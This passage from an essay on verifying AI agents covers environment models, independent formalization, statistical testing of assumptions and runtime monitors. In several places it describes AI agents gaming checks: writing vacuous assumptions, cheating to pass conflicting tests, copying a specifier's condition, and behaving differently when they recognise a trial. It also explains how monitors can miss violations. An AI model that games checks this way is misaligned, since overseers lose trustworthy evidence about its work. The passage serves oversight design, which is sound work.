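Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect doubts about the model. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a guarantee proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Whoever writes the model could inflate these figures by understating ε, so someone else has to estimate it.

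### Who would write the model

The paper ranks ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column below applies the ranking to the file server.

| Level | World model | For the file server |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the code | Nobody writes down how the server behaves |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network predicts the server's answers |
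| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made models | Engineers check that the generator takes their own model of the server seriously |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers who know the server check every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A proof connects "done" with the state of the disk |
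| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The agent is safe whatever the server does |

Engineers can write the environment model by hand if they know or control the surroundings, as they do for some aircraft controllers. For more complex surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues expect to need machine learning. One option they propose is for a language model to write the environment model as a program, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Human experts would then have to catch any false assumptions in the program.

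Dalrymple also set up a research programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme cancelled a competition for teams to develop specialised AI systems because general models were improving faster than expected. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), says £18 million once meant for training models will go to verification tools instead. The original plan also sought agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement is less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, and it is due to end in late 2027.

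Ammann expects fleets of AI agents to produce most of the formal work. People would mostly audit the specifications and assumptions, using tools that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. That is the right focus for people if the agents write their own environment models.

In the interview that ARIA published, Dalrymple said that a proof checker's feedback is much harder for an AI system to game than test results, because a proof must cover all cases. This is true when someone else writes the specification. If the AI writes the environment model, the proof must cover only the cases the AI chose to allow, which is none if the model contains "requires false".

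### Can anyone model the physical world?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone will soon write accurate models of the environments that matter most. Engineers verified the onboard software of the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. Software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, according to one analysis Dickson cites.

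Biological threats are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, but a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting conditions, and a map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson concludes that we can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

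A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dickson was arguing against a much more ambitious proposal than the real ones. The commenter noted that you can prove a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens without proving that arbitrary DNA is harmless. In the wider discussion, supporters of verification added that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, and that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. Critics answered that engineers seldom derive their models from those laws. Engineers instead measure how materials and machines behave, so their models are only as accurate as the measurements.

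Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They point out that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an AI carrying out a plan has to predict only the path it takes, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path. Even if the AI has an accurate model in its neural network, people may be unable to extract and audit it.

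Other supporters of formal methods claim only that verification is one imperfect layer of defence among several. It can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. They would use it to harden infrastructure that attackers target, such as remote-login software, and rely on other defences where the specification may be wrong. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is close to this position. It welcomes AI-written software with proofs but denies that such software can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

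Dickson's objection is strongest when a guarantee depends on the details of a physical process, and much weaker when the guarantee holds whatever the environment does. Dalrymple has suggested a verified firewall as one project for the ARIA programme. Its environment model could let the outside network send any data in any order, so the proof would need assumptions about the hardware but not about how attackers behave. The careful file agent's safety guarantee is similar, since it holds for every sequence of answers. An overseer should prefer guarantees like these where they exist. But guaranteeing that the careful agent finishes its moves requires an assumption about the server, which somebody has to write.

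### A statement fixed in advance

The simplest way to stop an author from adjusting a specification is to have someone else settle it first. Mathematicians had done this for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, before Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of it in November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read that much in a day, but experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

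The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after four checks:

1. The statement in Mathlib correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
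4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including two that come with proofs of their own correctness.

An author could also keep the statement but change a definition it relies on, much as the file agent's author could keep the word "done" but change its meaning. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by confirming that all 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones.

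These checks depend on the first one, which only people can do. Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025) points out that tools for comparing statements need a trusted party to write the statement. The Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement goes wrong, using a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles without errors but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI had released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

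Alpöge's release included three further theorems, about functions related to the one in the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib had no ready statements for them, so the release supplied its own, as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains. In two of them, a strict inequality excludes some zeros of these functions. Mathematicians make the same exclusion when they state the conjecture, so the statements are right, but a reader needs some number theory to see this. A proof checker cannot distinguish this exclusion from one that an author added to make the proof easier. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore published an explanation of why each statement says what it should.

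An agent's environment is harder to pin down in this way. The Riemann hypothesis concerns only mathematical objects, so its formal statement never goes out of date once experts agree on the wording. A description of a server may match what everybody intended and still be false, or become false at the next software update. The statement of the hypothesis is also short because Mathlib supplies the definitions. Often this is not so even in mathematics. For example, Xena describes a statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Few of the services an agent calls come with a vetted formal model. There may also be fewer people to check the model, since an agent's task may interest only its owner, while a famous conjecture attracts dozens of volunteers.

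Part of the method does carry over, because many agents call the same services. An overseer could have experts write one model of a file server, including every answer it can give, and use it for every agent. The agent's author could then propose additional assumptions, but each would show up as a difference from the experts' model. Experts would have to revise the model whenever the server changes.

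### Two authors who can't see each other's work

If there is no fixed model, the overseer can ask a second author to write one from the server's documentation, without access to the agent's code. This author can't tailor an assumption to a fault they haven't seen. The overseer then verifies the agent against the second model. If the agent fails, the verifier produces the sequence of events that led to the failure, and someone who knows the server can judge whether those events could happen.

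Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, tested a similar separation on coding tasks. Some tasks come with tests that contradict the written description, and a coding agent may then cheat to pass the tests. SpecGuard looks for such conflicts before the agent starts:

1. A model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean.
2. Another run of the model translates the tests into Lean.
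3. A third run writes code that connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether they conflict.

In one task, the description requires a program to write years with four digits, but someone has changed a test to expect "001" for the year 1. The specification gives "0001", so Lean can prove that no program that follows the specification will pass the test.

Biyani and Dvijotham introduced conflicts into 349 tasks. In the table, a conflict is detected if it has a Lean proof or if running the specification reveals a disagreement, and it is certified if it has a proof. An annotator inspected 15 certificates from each model.

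| Model | Detected | Certified | Faithful certificates, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 12 |

Of the 60 certificates, 52 were faithful to the task, two were weak and six were spurious. GPT-5.6 Sol certified the most conflicts, but Fable's certificates may be more reliable. The sample of 15 is too small to be sure. In one certificate, the connecting code reported a conflict without reading what the test required. The conflict was real but the proof was vacuous, so an overseer's verification tools need the same checks as an agent's.

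Biyani and Dvijotham also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the tasks without a formal specification. It wrongly cleared 39.8% of the conflicted tasks, compared with 8.1% for SpecGuard using the same model. But judging without a specification detected slightly more conflicts, 60.2% against 57.0%. SpecGuard cleared fewer conflicted tasks mainly because it answered "inconclusive" on 34.9% of them. An overseer who also holds back the inconclusive tasks would stop about 92% of the conflicted ones, but would also hold back about 24% of the sound ones. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard found nine, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve.

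The same model filled all three roles in each test, so the translations may share errors. Suppose each of two authors has a 10% chance of forgetting that the server can time out. Both forget 1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if they always make the same mistakes. When both forget, their agreement looks like confirmation. SpecGuard's results don't show where two runs of one model fall between these extremes. Different models would probably share fewer errors, but they may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data, and they would read the same incomplete documentation.

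Incomplete documentation also limits what a second author can add. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the changed test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned, so no specification faithful to the description could determine whether that behaviour was correct. If a server's documentation doesn't mention timeouts, a second author has no more reason than the first to include them.

### How often independent authors agree

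Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two language models formalize the same text in the same way. The texts were the eligibility rules for 96 clinical trials, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One model, the specifier, turned the rules into a formal condition in Dafny. The other, the implementer, wrote a program to decide who was eligible, and the verifier checked whether the program matched the condition.

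In a preliminary version, both models started from the same list of facts extracted from the text. The verifier accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt, but this showed very little, because the shared list prevented the models from interpreting the text differently. When each model read the text separately, agreement fell sharply.

| Specifier | Implementer | Agreement | Contradiction | One model missed something |
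|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 24.2% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 42.7% | 22.9% |

Even two runs of the same model disagreed on about four texts in ten. Some of this disagreement comes from Maji's instructions, which told the specifier to read the rules literally and the implementer to infer what the doctors intended. There were also no correct answers to compare with, so the figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. An overseer who uses this method should still expect many disagreements and needs somebody to settle them.

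One program in the third row passed by calling the specifier's condition instead of working out the rules. Excluding that program, agreement in the row is 13.2%. The two authors therefore need separate workspaces, and the overseer must check that neither has copied from the other.

### Translating the model back into English

The people who know most about a server may not be able to read temporal logic, so an overseer can have a model translate the assumptions into English for them. But a model that has seen the requirement a formula is meant to express may repeat the requirement instead of translating the formula. *claimcheck* avoids this by having one model translate the formal text into English without seeing the original requirement. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement, without seeing the formal text.

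In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The contract passes verification, but the translator describes a program that returns everything except the last element, and the judge detects the difference.

The researchers tested *claimcheck* on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewordings, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The table shows the average of the percentage of faithful texts accepted and the percentage of defective texts rejected.

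| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 84.0 | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| *claimcheck* | 93.1 | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 |

*claimcheck* improved on the second row mostly by accepting more of the faithful texts. On Lean, it rejected 88.4% of the defective texts, compared with 95.9% in the second row, so an overseer who cares most about missed defects might prefer the simpler method there. In a version where the judge could also see the formal text, the translation step added up to 27 points for the weakest judge and nothing for the strongest, so it may matter less as models improve.

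For the careless file agent, a blind translation of G(request → X done) would be something like "the server answers 'done' immediately after every request". An engineer who runs the server could reject that sentence at once, but a second model could do so only if the written requirement mentioned failures, because *claimcheck* compares two texts and has no information about the server.

### Testing assumptions against recorded behaviour

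An overseer who has logs from the server can test an assumption directly. Suppose that each run breaks the assumption with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other runs. The probability that n runs contain no violation is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

If p were 3/n or more, the probability of n runs without a violation would be at most e⁻³, which is just under 5%. After n such runs, the overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. For 300 runs, the bound is 1%.

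The bound is weak for rare failures. A server that breaks the assumption once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million such miles.

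The overseer also has to decide what counts as a run. If each run is a single request, 300 successes still allow a failure rate of almost 1% per request, which is far too high for an agent that makes 1,000 requests, so a run should cover the agent's whole job. If the model contains several assumptions, the overseer can count a run as a violation when any of them fails, and the bound then applies to the whole model.

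The runs must take place after the author submits the model. An author who has seen the logs can fit the assumptions to them, for example by ruling out every kind of failure that has not happened yet, and those logs will then contain no violations, however bad the assumptions are. The runs must also be independent. If the overseer makes all 300 within an hour, they provide little evidence about an outage that happens once a month.

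A more basic problem is that the agent may change its surroundings. The violation rate depends on who is using the server, so earlier runs bound the rate only for earlier users. Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a minute and has been receiving ten. The logs contain no failures, so "every request succeeds" passes the test. A new agent then sends 1,000 requests a minute, and most of them fail. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, noting that human drivers may become more aggressive around the cars once they get used to them. They advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

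An agent can also cause violations through the actions it chooses. If the server fails only for very large files, an agent that looks for large files will encounter failures far more often than they appear in the logs. If an assumption is not well-separated, the agent can make it false at will.

The overseer can reduce this problem by collecting runs with the new agent itself, at full speed, on files that have a backup. The bound then applies to that agent as long as it behaves as it did in the trial. It doesn't apply if an update changes the agent, or if the agent recognises the trial and behaves differently.

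### Watching the assumptions while the agent runs

Testing ends when the agent starts work, but the overseer can keep checking the assumptions with a monitor, a program that compares the environment model with what actually happens. Ammann includes monitoring in the plans for Safeguarded AI as an additional layer of defence.

A monitor can catch a broken safety assumption, such as "every request succeeds", at the step where it breaks. It can't catch a violation of a liveness assumption such as GF done, because another "done" could still come later. No log can confirm GF done either, since the server might never answer "done" again.

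The usual solution is to monitor a time limit instead. The overseer might require that any ten requests in a row include a "done". This is a safety assumption, so the monitor can raise an alarm at the tenth failure in a row. If the server always keeps to the limit, an agent that keeps asking will keep receiving "done", so the existing proof for the careful agent still applies. An alarm doesn't prove that the original assumption was false, because the eleventh request might have succeeded, but it warns the overseer that the agent may be waiting for a "done" that will never come.

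A monitor also has to be able to block the agent's actions in time. If it only writes reports, it will record the careless agent's deletion of a file without preventing it. The proof covers the agent until the first violation, when a blocking monitor halts it, so even the careless agent loses no files in this way. Somebody else then has to complete the unfinished move.

This works only if the monitor can detect the violation before the harm occurs. If the server answers "done" but has lost the copy, the log shows no violation. The monitor would have to read the copy back and compare it with the original before allowing the deletion, and even this can't rule out a later loss. The overseer should also make the monitor treat any answer that isn't in the environment model as a violation. Otherwise, an author who leaves "failed" off the list of possible answers also hides that failure from the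 monitor.

### Which check catches which assumption

The checks detect different faults, so an overseer needs several. Some need only the formal texts, while others need evidence about the real environment or a person who knows it.

| Bad assumption | Check that catches it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions contradict each other or exclude every relevant situation | Vacuity check | Consistent assumptions that are false |
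| Assumption is stronger than the proof needs | Remove or weaken it and run the proof again | A false assumption that exactly fits a fault in the code |
| System can make the assumption false | Well-separation check | False assumptions that the system can't influence |
| Assumption excludes only the cases in which the code fails | Compute the weakest assumption, or verify against a fixed model | Errors in the fixed model, or a reviewer who wrongly approves the weakest assumption |
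| Possible event is missing from the interface | Interface written by the overseer | Events that the overseer doesn't know about, or answers that don't mean what they seem to |
| Formal text differs from the written description | Blind translation or a second, independent formalization | Mistakes in the description, and errors that both authors share |
| Assumption often fails in practice | Runs recorded after the author submits the model | Failures rarer than about 3 in n runs, and changes that the agent causes |
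| Safety assumption fails during use | Monitor that can block the agent | Violations that the monitor can't see, or sees too late |
| Liveness assumption fails during use | Monitor with a time limit | Harm from delays shorter than the limit |
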